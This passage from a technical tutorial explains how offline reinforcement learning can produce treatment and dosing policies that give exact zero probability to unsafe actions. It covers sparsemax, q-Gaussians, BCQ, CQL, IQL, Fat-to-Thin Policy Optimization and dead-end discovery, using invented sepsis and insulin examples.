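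Not every entropy produces zero probabilities. Kim derives a rule from the Kaniadakis entropy, whose slope at zero is infinite, so low-scoring options still get small positive probabilities. These shrink more slowly than softmax's as scores fall, so the rule would be worse than softmax for ruling out treatments.

### Bell curves that end

With continuous doses, "zero probability" needs a more careful definition. A policy that draws from a smooth density has zero chance of giving exactly 4.2713 units, even if it often gives doses very close to that. Martins, Treviso and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Continuous Distributions and Fenchel-Young Losses*, call a density sparse only if it is zero over a set of positive size, such as every dose above 6 units, and not just at isolated points.

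A Gaussian is never sparse because it contains an exponential. The remedy is to replace this with the **q-exponential**:

exp_q(x) = [1 + (1 − q)x]₊^(1/(1 − q))

The plus sign means that a negative value inside the brackets is replaced by zero. As q approaches 1, the function approaches the ordinary exponential. At q = 0, it is the straight line 1 + x when x is above −1, and zero otherwise.

Putting this function into the formula for a bell curve with centre m gives the **q-Gaussian**:

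π(a) = (1/Z) exp_q( −(a − m)² / (2σ²) )

Here Z is the constant that makes the total probability 1, and σ sets the width. For q below 1, the bracket reaches zero when (1 − q)(a − m)² = 2σ². The curve therefore ends at a distance of

w = σ √( 2/(1 − q) )

on either side of the centre. When q is between 1 and 3, the curve has no end and its tails are heavier than a Gaussian's. At q = 2 it is the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no standard deviation.

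The simplest bounded case is q = 0, where the curve is a parabola:

π(a) = (3/(4w)) (1 − (a − m)²/w²), for doses between m − w and m + w

Martins and colleagues describe this parabola as the continuous counterpart of sparsemax. Sparsemax has an entropy index of 2 and the curve has an index of 0, because the two indices are related by q = 2 − d. They are easy to mix up. For example, Da Costa and Modenesi's formula for sparse policies uses an index of 2 in the q-exponential, which by their own definition gives a heavy tail with no zeros.

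### The 3-to-6-unit dose again

The earlier dosing example had a safe range of 3 to 6 units and a Gaussian with mean 4.5 and standard deviation 0.67, which put about 2.5% of doses outside the range. A parabolic distribution with half-width w has a standard deviation of w/√5. With the same mean and standard deviation, w is 1.5, so the curve runs from 3 to 6 and no dose falls outside the range.

The parabola also avoids the problem with clipping, which turned every excessive draw into the maximum dose. It falls to zero at both limits, so only about 5.6% of doses lie within 0.3 units of either one. To draw a dose, a program can pick three numbers uniformly at random between 3 and 6 and use the middle one.

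Bounded curves with other values of q can be much wider. Each of these has the same mean and standard deviation:

| q | Possible doses | Doses outside 3–6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 to 6.0 | none |
| 0.5 | 2.7 to 6.3 | 0.8% |
| 0.9 | 1.3 to 7.7 | 2.2% |
| 1 (Gaussian) | no limit | 2.5% |

The perfect fit at q = 0 depends on the numbers in the example, because the formula doesn't include the safe range. If the learner placed the centre at 5 units instead of 4.5, the parabola would run from 3.5 to 6.5, and 7.4% of doses would exceed 6, compared with 6.8% for a Gaussian centred at 5. The parabola would still rule out doses above 6.5, while about 1.3% of the Gaussian's doses would be above that level. A bounded curve in the wrong place can therefore break a limit more often than an unbounded one, although its doses can't exceed the limit by more than a fixed amount.

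Bounded curves aren't generally better for learning either. In *q-Exponential Family For Policy Optimization*, Zhu, Shah and colleagues (2024) compared members of the family on standard control problems and found that heavy-tailed ones were usually more effective. The reason to choose a bounded curve is safety, which depends on where the limits fall.

### Learning the limits from the values

Li and colleagues derive the limits from the estimated values. They modify the Bellman equation so that the value of a state is

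V(s) = max over π of ∫ [ Q(s, a) π(a|s) + μ π(a|s)(1 − π(a|s)) ] da

where Q(s, a) is still the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. They call this update the **quasi-optimal Bellman operator**. It is Lee and colleagues' problem with an integral over doses in place of a sum, and μ corresponds to α/2.

The solution can be pictured by plotting estimated value as a curve over all possible doses, then lowering a horizontal line from the curve's highest point until the area under the curve and above the line equals 2μ. The policy can choose any dose where the curve is above the line, with a probability density proportional to the height above it, and gives all other doses zero density. If the curve has two peaks, the permitted doses may form two separate ranges, which a single bell curve cannot represent.

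For a curve with one smooth peak, suppose the value falls by k(a − m)² as the dose moves away from the best dose m. If the line cuts the curve at a distance w from the peak, the area above it is (4/3)kw³. Setting this equal to 2μ gives

w = ( 3μ / (2k) )^(1/3)

and the resulting policy is exactly the parabola, the q-Gaussian with q = 0. The cube root makes the range respond slowly to μ, so a designer who wants to halve the range has to cut μ to an eighth.

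Suppose survival falls by two percentage points when the dose is one unit from the best, so that k = 0.02. With μ = 0.045, the policy chooses doses from 3 to 6 units, and survival at either end of that range is 4.5 points lower than at the best dose. Cutting μ to about 0.0056 narrows the range to 3.75–5.25 units and reduces the loss at the ends to about 1.1 points.

The range also adapts to the patient, because k is larger and the range narrower where small changes in dose matter more. This is an advantage over a fixed cap if the learner estimates k accurately. If it estimates k as 0.0025 instead of 0.02, perhaps because the records contain few extreme doses, the range doubles in width to 1.5–7.5 units. A smooth peak of this form is also symmetrical, so the policy permits doses as far above the best one as below it. This is a problem with insulin, because too much can kill within hours, while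 slightly too little may do no lasting harm.

Probability density depends on the unit of dose, so a designer who switches from milligrams to micrograms also has to multiply μ by 1,000 to keep the policy the same.

Li and colleagues prove that, compared with the ordinary Bellman update, the operator raises a state's value by at most μ and lowers it by at most μ(C − 1), where C is a cap on the probability density. They also prove that the policy spreads evenly over the permitted doses as μ grows, and concentrates on a single dose as μ shrinks and the cap rises. The even spread makes sense only if the dose has upper and lower limits.

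A proof also bounds the error of the learned values. Part of the error comes from limited data, and another part comes from the bonus and grows with μ. The proof assumes that the behaviour policy gave every dose a positive minimum density in every state. Hospital records don't satisfy this, since doctors avoid some doses altogether, and no policy can satisfy it when the dose has no upper limit. The bound therefore doesn't cover dangerous doses that doctors never gave, which is the case that matters most here.

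### Errors in the published formulas

*Fat-to-Thin Policy Optimization* (Zhu, Wang and Nagai, 2025), which trains a bounded q-Gaussian with the help of a heavy-tailed one, gives a formula for the normalizing constant Z that lacks a factor of √2. Zhu, Shah and colleagues print the same formula. At q = 0 it equals 4σ/3, or about 1.33σ, but integrating the curve directly gives 4√2σ/3, or about 1.89σ. Anyone who programs a policy with the published constant will get probabilities that add up to 1.41 instead of 1.

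The error doesn't move the limits or change the shape of the curve, and it cancels when a program compares two q-Gaussians that both contain it. Zhu, Wang and Nagai call σ the standard deviation, which could cause more trouble because at q = 0 the standard deviation is only 0.63σ. Someone who set σ to 0.67 in the dosing example would get a range of about 3.6 to 5.4 units instead of 3 to 6.

Li and colleagues' formula for the parabola has three wrong signs. As printed, it puts the centre at minus the best dose, gives zero probability to doses near that centre, and gives increasing probability to doses farther away. Their definition of the permitted doses also reverses an inequality. A dose is permitted when the area above its level is less than 2μ, not more. Their formula for the limits is correct and agrees with the integration above.

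### Other ways to get exact zeros

An **action mask** is a list of forbidden treatments for each state. The program sets their probabilities to zero and rescales the others. If the mask forbids the third treatment in the first example, softmax gives the other two 0.55 and 0.45. The two approaches differ in what decides the zeros:

| Policy | What decides the zeros | What it can permit |
|---|---|---|
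| Mask with softmax | a list made beforehand | any set of treatments |
| Truncated Gaussian | limits set beforehand | one range of doses |
| Beta | limits set beforehand | one range of doses |
| Deterministic | the highest estimated value | one treatment |
| Sparsemax | estimated values and α | any set of treatments |
| q-Gaussian, q below 1 | learned centre and width | one range of doses |

A truncated Gaussian redraws any sample that falls outside the limits, so it doesn't pile up probability at the maximum dose as clipping does. The Beta distribution is closely related to the q-Gaussian. With both of its parameters set to 2, and stretched to run from 3 to 6, it is exactly the parabola in the dosing example. Unlike a q-Gaussian with a fixed q, a Beta policy can learn other shapes between its limits. In Zhu, Shah and colleagues' experiments, the Beta policy generally did no better than the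 Gaussian.

Masks can also be built into learning. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) starts from a reference policy that is meant to stay within a safe set of states. It multiplies that policy's probabilities by exp(Q/α) and rescales them, so the learned policy favours actions with high Q-values but can never choose one to which the reference policy gives zero probability.

Which actions the policy rules out then depends on the reference policy. Lim and colleagues say that people can specify the unsafe actions for each state by hand in small problems, but that this becomes impractical in complex ones. They instead fit the reference policy to records that contain only safe behaviour. They acknowledge that the fitted policy may still give some probability to actions that lead outside the safe set, so it is no longer guaranteed to rule those actions out. For continuous actions,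 they use clipped or squashed Gaussians, which rule out only actions beyond the equipment's limits.

A mask and sparsemax can work together. A pharmacist could list the absolute contraindications, and sparsemax could then choose among the remaining treatments. The forbidden drugs would stay excluded even if the program's estimates for them were badly wrong.

### A low estimate is not the same as a hazard

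Sparsemax on its own has no such protection, because it only compares estimated values. Return to the first example and suppose that the third treatment is as bad as before, but a few lucky outcomes in the records raise its estimate from −0.5 to 1.0:

| Estimated value | Sparsemax | Softmax |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 1.0 (really −0.5) | 0.40 | 0.35 |

Sparsemax now gives the bad treatment a higher probability than softmax does, because the feature that removes low-scoring treatments also shifts probability towards high-scoring ones, whether or not the scores are accurate.

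The result is worse in the sepsis example. Treatment C's estimated survival is 100%, based on only three patients, and is 22 points higher than A's. That lead is larger than α = 0.1, so sparsemax gives C to every patient and never chooses either of the two better treatments. True survival is 50%. With the same α, softmax gives C to 84% of patients and the other treatments to the rest, for a true survival of about 54%. Both results are poor, but sparsemax does worse because it rules out the better treatments.

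Underestimating a good treatment can exclude it. Suppose the records contained only 30 uses of treatment B instead of 300. Its true survival rate is 74%, but there would be about a one in four chance that the records showed 20 or fewer survivors. B's estimate would then be more than 10 points below A's, and with α = 0.1 the policy would give B zero probability. Lee and colleagues present this kind of exclusion as an advantage during online learning because the program doesn't waste time retrying actions with very low estimates, but it saves time only if those estimates are right.

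Whether a treatment gets zero probability also depends on the other treatments available. Adding the same amount to every value leaves the sparsemax policy unchanged, so it always permits at least one treatment, even if every option in a state is dangerous. A fixed α also permits too much loss for the sickest patients, because a small absolute loss can be a large share of their chance of survival. Tang and colleagues made their permitted loss a percentage for the same reason. Suppose three treatments offer survival of 20%, 19% and 15%. With α = 0.1, sparsemax chooses the third 3% of the time, although it cuts survival by a quarter compared with the first.

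Even perfect estimates help only if the reward reflects the harm. Li and colleagues note that explicit safety limits are hard to specify in medicine, so researchers usually give dangerous actions a low reward instead. Zhu, Wang and Nagai do the same and concede that a higher reward may not always mean a safer policy. In the earlier example, the dangerous treatment has 80% survival but leaves some survivors with a permanent injury, while the safe one has 78% survival. If the reward leaves out the injury, sparsemax with α = 0.1 gives the dangerous treatment to 60% of patients. To bring that to zero, the designer would have to penalize each use by at least the equivalent of a 12-point drop in survival, and a smaller penalty would only make the treatment less common.

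## How are policies learned from records, and why do exact zeros break the usual methods?

In the earlier sepsis example, a learner that relied on its estimates chose treatment C because all three patients who received it had survived. Four methods for preventing this mistake are widely used. Two of them train the policy with a formula that fails if the policy can assign zero probability to a logged action.

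### Four ways to stay close to the data

**Behavioural cloning** ignores outcomes and copies the doctors. It adjusts the policy to maximise the average of ln π(a|s), the log-probability that the policy gives to each logged action. The example records contain 500 uses of A, 300 of B and 3 of C, so the cloned policy chooses them 62%, 37% and 0.4% of the time. Cloning can't overestimate the value of C because it doesn't estimate values, but it repeats the doctors' mistakes as often as they made them. In robot simulations by Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, cloning did best when an expert had produced the records and poorly when the expert had acted at random 30% of the time.

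**Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ)**, which they introduced in the same paper, uses the cloned policy as a filter. A model of the logged data proposes several actions, a second network adjusts each one slightly, and the program takes the one with the highest estimated value. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues, 2019) simplified this for problems with a fixed list of actions. The program considers an action only if its probability under the cloned policy is more than a set fraction of the most probable action's. Treatment B is 0.6 times as probable as A, and C is 0.006 times as probable, so a threshold of 0.3 removes C and the program picks A. The program applies the same filter when it passes values back to earlier decisions, so C's inflated estimate doesn't affect them.

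BCQ therefore gives exactly zero probability to actions that are rare in the records. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup prove that a policy restricted to logged actions does at least as well as the behaviour policy, but their proof requires an action to always have the same result in a given state, which isn't true of patients. The threshold matters because a rule that allowed every logged action would also allow C. On Atari video games, with 10 million logged decisions from a half-trained player, Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues found that most offline methods did worse than that player. BCQ matched or beat the player, even when the player's random moves were removed.

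**Conservative Q-learning (CQL)** leaves every action available and lowers the estimates of those with little data. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a term to the training objective that pushes down the values of actions the learner might choose and pushes up those of logged actions. In a simple table of values, the result is

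Q(a) = estimate − η ( μ(a)/π_D(a) − 1 )

where π_D is the behaviour policy, μ is the distribution of actions being pushed down, and η sets the strength. If μ treats A, B and C equally and η is 0.01, the estimate for C drops from 1.00 to 0.12, while A and B barely move. With a large enough η, the learned value of a policy is, with high probability, no higher than its true value. The proof assumes that the doctors sometimes chose every treatment in every recorded state.

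CQL's penalty would be just as large if C saved every patient. *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026) describes test problems in which three of the ten actions never appear in the logs. Some of these were the best choice, and a learner could have inferred this from similar problems, but CQL's penalty does not distinguish them from harmful actions. CQL also changes only the values, so a softmax policy with α = 0.1 would still choose C about 0.08% of the time, while sparsemax would never choose it.

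**Implicit Q-learning (IQL)** never uses the value of an action outside the records. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) replaces the value of the best action with an expectile, a lopsided average over the logged actions. At an expectile of 0.9, values above this average count nine times as much as values below it. As the expectile approaches 1, the average approaches the highest logged value. Because values still pass back from state to state, IQL can join a good start from one patient's record to a good finish from another's.

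In the example, the ordinary average of the logged values is 0.766. The 0.9 expectile is 0.779, which is almost exactly A's true value, and the three lucky patients hardly affect it. The expectile rises to 0.83 at 0.99 and to 0.95 at 0.999, so pushing it towards the maximum brings back the original error.

IQL then trains a policy by weighted cloning. It multiplies each logged action's log-probability by exp(advantage/0.1) and maximises the total, where 0.1 is a temperature the designer chooses. With these weights, each use of C counts about nine times as much as a use of A. (The original paper leaves a minus sign out of this loss, so minimising it as printed would make good actions less likely. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) includes the minus sign.)

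| Method | A | B | C | True survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest estimate, no safeguard | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50.0% |
| Behavioural cloning | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.004 | 76.4% |
| BCQ, threshold 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 78.0% |
| CQL with sparsemax, α = 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0 | 76.9% |
| IQL, expectile 0.9, temperature 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 75.9% |

All four methods avoid the disastrous result in the first row. Their ranking depends on the invented numbers. If C were a new drug that actually saved everyone, BCQ and CQL would still exclude it, and IQL would move from last place to second, with 77.7% survival compared with BCQ's 78.0%.

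### The logarithm of zero

Cloning and IQL both train the policy on ln π(a|s) for logged actions. This works for a Gaussian policy, but a sparse policy gives some doses a density of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

A hospital with 25 fixed treatments can avoid the problem by calculating sparsemax directly from the values. For continuous doses, researchers usually train a neural network to output the centre and width of a curve, and fit that curve to the logged doses. The table compares three curves centred on 4.5 units: the earlier Gaussian with standard deviation 0.67, the parabola from 3 to 6, and a Cauchy curve (the q-Gaussian with q = 2) with scale 0.67.

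| Logged dose | ln density, Gaussian | ln density, parabola | ln density, Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| 5.9 | −2.7 | −2.7 | −2.4 |
| 5.99 | −3.0 | −5.0 | −2.5 |
| 6.1 | −3.4 | −∞ | −2.6 |
| 8.0 | −14.2 | −∞ | −4.1 |

One logged dose of 6.1 units makes the whole batch's average minus infinity. If the doctors' doses followed the Gaussian, about 2.5% would fall outside the parabola. Programs commonly train on batches of 256 records, and only about one batch in 700 would contain no such dose.

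The program can't recover by moving the curve a little. A dose of 8 units has zero density before and after a small shift, so the calculation doesn't show which direction to move the curve. Doses just inside the limit have too much influence. A logged dose of 5.99 units affects the centre of the parabola about 30 times as strongly as the centre of the Gaussian.

Weighting the records by advantage doesn't help either. A good dose outside the policy's range still has a log-probability of minus infinity, and a bad dose outside it with a weight of zero gives zero times minus infinity, which a computer reports as an error.

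The training objective rewards a policy for covering whatever the doctors did, but a sparse policy is meant to leave some of those actions out. A bounded curve has a finite average log-probability only if it covers every logged dose with nonzero weight. If a nurse once typed 60 units instead of 6, a curve centred on 4.5 would have to stretch to 60 to include that record.

### Makeshift repairs

The crudest fix is to drop the logged doses that fall outside the curve. Zhu, Shah and colleagues report that this makes learning extremely slow or prevents it. Those doses are often the ones needed to improve the policy. If the best dose is 7 units and the curve ends at 6, the program discards every record that could show where the policy should move.

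Instead, they tried replacing each logged dose outside the policy's range with the closest of several doses drawn from the current policy. With ten draws from the parabola, the closest to either 6.1 or 8 is typically about 5.5, so the program can no longer distinguish a dose just outside the range from one far outside it. In their offline robot experiments, the replacement "did not help much".

Zhu, Wang and Nagai found the same and attribute this to the number of dimensions. A robot with six motors needs six numbers per action, and they say that few draws then land near the edge of the permitted region. With the parabola, however, draws lie closer to the edge on average as the number of dimensions grows. In n dimensions, their average squared distance from the centre is n/(n + 4) of the squared limit, which rises from 0.2 in one dimension to 0.6 in six. A more likely reason is that matching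 all six numbers at once takes far more draws, so the closest draw is usually a poor substitute.

Another repair reverses the comparison. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another, and its value depends on the order. Fitting a policy to logged actions amounts to minimising the forward KL, which averages over the actions in the records. The **reverse KL** averages over the policy's own actions:

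KL(policy ‖ behaviour) = E[ ln π(a|s) − ln π_D(a|s) ], with a drawn from π

The policy never draws a dose outside its own support, so ln π stays finite. But the program now has to estimate π_D, and this version contains no information about which doses worked. It also learned very slowly when Zhu, Wang and Nagai tried it on a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah. They suspect this is because the draws stay near the peak of the curve and do little to shift it.

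Other researchers keep the sparse policy as a target and train a Gaussian to resemble it. *Offline Reinforcement Learning via Tsallis Regularization* derives sparsemax policies, which suit the aim of staying within the data, but its algorithm for continuous actions, TAWAC, trains a Gaussian to approximate them. Training is easier this way, but the learned policy has no exact zeros because a Gaussian gives every action a positive density.

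### Fat-to-Thin Policy Optimization

Zhu, Wang and Nagai presented *Fat-to-Thin Policy Optimization* (ICLR 2025) as the first deep-learning method for training sparse policies offline. It uses two policies. The "fat" one, called the proposal, is a q-Gaussian with q = 2, whose heavy tails give every logged dose a finite log-probability. The "thin" one, called the actor, is a q-Gaussian with q = 0, the bounded parabola. The proposal learns from the records, the actor learns from the proposal, and only the actor chooses treatments.

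Each round of training goes like this:

1. The program draws a batch of states and logged actions, and looks up Q and V, which it trains separately with a standard method.
2. It gives each action a weight w = [1 + (Q − V)/τ]₊, where the plus sign again turns negative numbers into zero and τ is a temperature.
3. It updates the proposal to increase the average of w ln π_fat(a|s).
4. It draws new actions from the actor.
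5. It copies the centre of the proposal to the actor.
6. It updates the actor to reduce the reverse KL between the actor and the proposal.

The reverse KL failed on its own, but here step 5 puts the actor in the right region, so the actor doesn't have to find it. The proposal also has positive density everywhere, so the comparison in step 6 never takes the logarithm of zero.

The Cauchy proposal's heavy tails make it less sensitive than the Gaussian to a few extreme doses in the records. In the table above, the penalty for a dose of 8 units is 14.2 under the Gaussian but only 4.1 under the Cauchy curve.

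The weights in step 2 replace IQL's exponential weights, which are always positive. With τ = 0.1, the program ignores any action whose advantage is below −0.1. If the records gave treatment C its true survival of 50%, each use of C would get an exponential weight of 0.06 and a new weight of zero. But in the example C's estimated survival is 100%, so the new rule gives it a weight of 3.2, against about 1 for A. This still wrongly favours C, though less than the exponential weight of 9.1 does. A weight of zero doesn't guarantee a probability of zero, because it only removes a record's influence on the proposal. The actor may still cover that dose if it lies close enough to the centre.

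Anyone who programs the method from the paper should check its recipe for drawing actions, which contains a sign error. The paper prints the recipe's internal index as (q − 1)/(3 − q), but solving the formula just before it gives (q + 1)/(3 − q). With the printed version, setting q = 2 gives an ordinary Gaussian, and setting q = 0 gives a flatter curve with q = −3. Even with the sign corrected, draws at q = 0 reach 1.73σ from the centre, while the density falls to zero at 1.41σ, so about 5% of the actor's draws would have zero density. Multiplying the draws by 0.82 fixes this. The pseudocode also draws actions before it moves the centre, which can leave a few of them outside the moved curve.

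### A bias in the actor's training

Step 6 doesn't calculate the reverse KL exactly. It uses an estimator from Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a widely used blog post. For an action b drawn from the actor, let

r = π_fat(b) / π_thin(b)

The KL is then the average of −ln r. A simple average of −ln r is unbiased but noisy, since individual terms can be negative even though the KL never is. Schulman adds r − 1 to each term:

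k = r − 1 − ln r

Adding r − 1 ensures that no term is negative. For two Gaussians whose centres are a tenth of a standard deviation apart, this reduces the noise from 20 times the true KL to about 1.4 times. The addition doesn't change the average of the estimate as long as r averages exactly 1, because r − 1 then averages zero.

For a bounded actor it doesn't. The average of r over the actor's draws is an integral over the actor's support S:

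E[r] = ∫_S π_thin(b) · π_fat(b)/π_thin(b) db = ∫_S π_fat(b) db = 1 − M

where M is the share of the proposal's probability that lies outside the actor's support. If the actor covered everything the proposal does, M would be zero. Here the proposal has endless tails and the actor ends, so M is always positive, and

E[k] = KL − M

The estimator is therefore too low by exactly M. The claim by Zhu, Wang and Nagai that it is unbiased holds only when the actor's support isn't narrower than the proposal's.

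The error can be large. When both curves have the same centre and the same σ, exactly half of the Cauchy curve's probability lies within the actor's limits, so M = 0.5. The true KL is then 0.745, but the estimator averages 0.245.

M also shrinks as the actor widens, so minimising KL − M gives a different width from minimising KL. With a Cauchy proposal of scale g, the true KL is lowest when the actor extends 3.26g on either side of the centre, while the biased version is lowest at 2.30g, about 30% narrower. For example, if the proposal is centred on 4.5 units with g = 0.67, minimising the exact KL gives an actor that covers about 2.3 to 6.7 units and puts 13% of its doses outside the safe range of 3 to 6. Minimising the biased version gives one that covers about 3.0 to 6.0. This closely matches the safe range only by coincidence, since neither calculation uses that range.

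This comparison assumes that the program accounts for how its draws shift as the curve changes width. Many programs instead treat the draws as fixed numbers, and the pseudocode doesn't specify which to do. With fixed draws, the updates widen the curve on average, whatever its current width, because occasional draws near the edge, where the actor's density is almost zero and r is enormous, push the limits apart. Two programmers could therefore follow the same description and get policies that rule out different doses. Using the plain average of −ln r and accounting for the shift in the draws would remove both problems but add noise.

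### Tests on simulated robots

Zhu, Wang and Nagai tested the method on a simulated dosing problem and on nine robot datasets from D4RL, a standard collection for offline learning. The robot datasets cover three simulated robots: HalfCheetah, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. Each robot has a "medium", a "medium-replay" and a "medium-expert" dataset, named for the skill of the policies that produced them. They trained each algorithm for a million steps from 10 random starting points.

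On most of the robot datasets, the sparse actor matched the best of the full-support methods, which included IQL and TAWAC, and it sometimes beat them. The comparison slightly favours the sparse actor, because its designers tuned both its learning rate and its temperature on these tasks, while the competitors mostly kept their published temperatures and had only their learning rates tuned. Still, giving some actions zero probability didn't lower its scores here, though many researchers had expected it would.

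They then changed one part at a time:

| Change | Effect on final score |
|---|---|
| Train the actor with SPOT, a more complex method | about the same; slightly better on 3 datasets |
| Use the heavy-tailed proposal alone, with no actor | about the same |
| Replace the proposal with a squashed Gaussian | clearly worse, except on medium-replay hopper |

The second row is the most informative. The actor adds nothing to the score there, so the good results come from the heavy-tailed proposal, and the second policy contributes only the bounded support. This fits earlier experiments by Zhu, Shah and colleagues, who left the bounded q-Gaussian out of their published comparison because it did so badly offline.

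Training the actor took about 15 hours, compared with 6 for IQL, 6.5 for TAWAC and 8.5 for a method called InAC. Once trained, it chooses an action about as quickly as a Gaussian policy does. Training for nine hours longer than IQL would matter little to a hospital if the doses the actor excluded were the dangerous ones.

The robot tests can't settle that, because they measure how well a robot moves and have no list of forbidden actions. A comparison on HalfCheetah is more relevant. IQL with a clipped Gaussian concentrated probability at the motors' limits, as clipping does with doses, and the bounded actor avoided this.

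### What decides the limits

The algorithm doesn't tie the actor's support to known hazards. Logged actions with good estimated values determine the support's centre, and the proposal's shape determines its width. Suppose the safe limit is 6 units, but doctors have habitually given 7, and the harm appears months later and isn't part of the reward. The proposal settles on 7. An actor that reaches 1.5 units either way then chooses doses between 5.5 and 8.5 and exceeds the safe limit 93% of the time, even though it gives exactly zero probability to doses outside that range. Zhu, Wang and Nagai restrict their claims to problems where the reward already includes safety, and leave other problems to later work.

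The actor may not stay within the data either. It covers every dose between its limits, including any that doctors never gave. If doctors gave 4 or 6 units but never 5, an actor centred on 4 with a reach of 1.5 would still cover 5.

Later research has mostly concentrated on this second gap. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts an action as supported if its density under the behaviour policy is above a small threshold, and penalises the learned policy only for leaving the supported region. This penalty is soft, so the policy can still leave the region if the estimated reward is high enough. *LASER* (2026) sets the stricter goal of keeping the learned policy's support within the behaviour policy's. It notes that the usual penalties on the distance between the two policies may fail to exclude unfamiliar actions, or may keep the learned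 policy too close to the behaviour policy.

Both papers define the permitted actions by what is in the records, so a harmful dose that doctors often gave would be permitted. Truncating the actor's curve at a pharmacist's limit would exclude dangerous doses regardless of the records, but someone would have to know that limit for each patient.

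## How can a learner tell which treatments are dangerous?

A hospital can rule out a dangerous dose if a pharmacist knows the limit. For many combinations of patient and treatment, nobody has written down a limit, so a program has to infer it, most naturally from the hospital's own records. But doctors avoid the treatments they expect to do the most harm, so the records contain few examples of the worst hazards, and better doctors leave even fewer.

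Li and colleagues' error bound doesn't cover these hazards, because it assumes that doctors gave each dose at least occasionally. A hospital could meet that condition only by occasionally giving patients doses that its doctors believe are lethal.

### Harmful, or never tried?

Suppose the sepsis example had two more treatments. Doctors gave D to 200 patients, of whom 60 survived, and never gave E to anyone. A program should avoid both for now, D because there is evidence that it is harmful and E because there is no evidence about it.

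Training can erase that difference. Suppose a program keeps a table of estimated death risks and updates an entry whenever a record shows that treatment. E's entry never changes, so E looks like the safest treatment if every entry starts at 0 and like certain death if every entry starts at 1. Fatemi and colleagues note that a pessimistic start satisfies a condition of their safety proof but may mark every untried treatment as fatal. A neural network has no such table, so its estimate for E depends on which other treatments it represents as similar.

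Keeping a count beside each estimate would preserve the difference. Doctors might then consider a careful trial of E, but they would need a very good reason to try D again. Counts also help doctors judge a treatment that has caused no deaths so far. If n patients received a treatment and none died, the true death rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Thirty uses without a death are compatible with a death rate of 10%, and ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 such uses. For treatment C, which three patients were lucky to survive, the exact calculation allows a death rate of up to 63%.

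### Why strong drugs can look deadly

Large counts don't help if doctors chose the treatment because of how ill the patient was. Take an invented drug that improves everyone's chances, and 2,000 patients, half of them severely ill:

| Patients | Survived with the drug | Survived without it |
|---|---|---|
| Milder | 92 of 100 (92%) | 810 of 900 (90%) |
| Severe | 450 of 900 (50%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
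| All | 542 of 1,000 (54%) | 850 of 1,000 (85%) |

Both groups did better with the drug, but overall, patients who received it did much worse, because doctors gave it mainly to people who were already likely to die. Epidemiologists call this **confounding by indication**. A program that put all these patients into one state would estimate that the drug lowers survival by 31 points, and sparsemax with α = 0.1 would never choose it. Among every 1,000 severely ill patients, 100 more would die than if all of them had received the drug.

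The remedy is to compare patients who were equally ill, but that works only as far as the records describe how ill they were. Komorowski and colleagues used 48 variables to sort patients into 750 groups, and any group that mixes milder and sicker patients has the same problem on a smaller scale. Doctors also react to signs that nobody enters in the database. Collecting more records of the same kind would reduce the margin of error but wouldn't correct the wrong answer.

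The bias can also make a treatment look safer than it is. If surgeons operate only on patients strong enough to survive, the operation will have a better record than it would among patients in general.

### Learning from deaths

Fatemi and colleagues developed **dead-end discovery**, which looks for treatments to avoid instead of the best treatment. They reason that records may contain enough evidence to show that a treatment should be avoided, even where they can't identify the best one. A dead-end is a state from which the patient will die whatever anyone does. The opposite is a rescue state, from which some course of treatment is certain to lead to recovery.

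The program learns two value functions from the same records, without discounting later rewards:

- Q_D comes from a reward of −1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise.
- Q_R comes from a reward of +1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise.

If the patient gets the best possible care afterwards, −Q_D(s, a) is the probability of death after treatment a, and Q_R(s, a) is the probability of recovery. If every patient either dies or recovers, perfect estimates would satisfy Q_R = 1 + Q_D, and one function would be enough. But learned estimates contain errors, so the program raises an alarm only when both functions indicate danger.

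The minimum probability of death has three parts:

−Q_D(s, a) = P_D + F_D + M_D

P_D is the chance that the treatment moves the patient into a dead-end, F_D is the chance that the patient dies at once, and M_D is the chance that the patient dies later despite the best care. Suppose a treatment has a 20% chance of leading to a dead-end, a 10% chance of immediate death, and a 70% chance of leading to states where a tenth of patients die even with the best care. Then P_D + F_D + M_D = 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.07 = 0.37.

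From this, Fatemi and colleagues derive a cap on how often a policy may choose the treatment:

π(a|s) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a)

The policy may choose the treatment above with a probability of at most 63%. For a treatment with a minimum death risk of 80%, the limit is 20%, and it is zero only when death is certain.

This cap protects patients only weakly. Suppose one treatment carries an 80% risk of death and another 10%. A policy may still choose the first 20% of the time, and 24% of patients then die instead of 10%. The cap can even force a policy to do harm, because it also limits the best treatment. If the only two treatments have survival rates of 70% and 30%, the caps are 0.7 and 0.3, so the policy has to give 30% of patients the worse treatment. Overall survival is then 58%, when it would be 70% if everyone got the better treatment.

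Sometimes no policy satisfies the caps. A policy's probabilities have to add up to 1, but in the earlier example with survival rates of 20%, 19% and 15%, the caps add up to only 0.54. In a dead-end, every cap is zero. With 25 treatments this is rarer, because it happens only when the average chance of survival across them is below 4%.

### Dead-ends in hospital records

On real records, Fatemi and colleagues flagged treatments instead of applying the cap. Their data covered 19,611 sepsis patients, of whom 1,881 died, with 44 variables and the usual 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor. They gave a treatment a red flag if its Q_D was below −0.25 and its Q_R was below 0.75. They flagged a patient's state in the same way, using the median value across the 25 treatments because the highest value was too likely to be an error.

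They report results for the fifth of patients they had held back from training:

| Hours before the end of the record | Treatments flagged, patients who died | Treatments flagged, survivors | States flagged, patients who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 2.7% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
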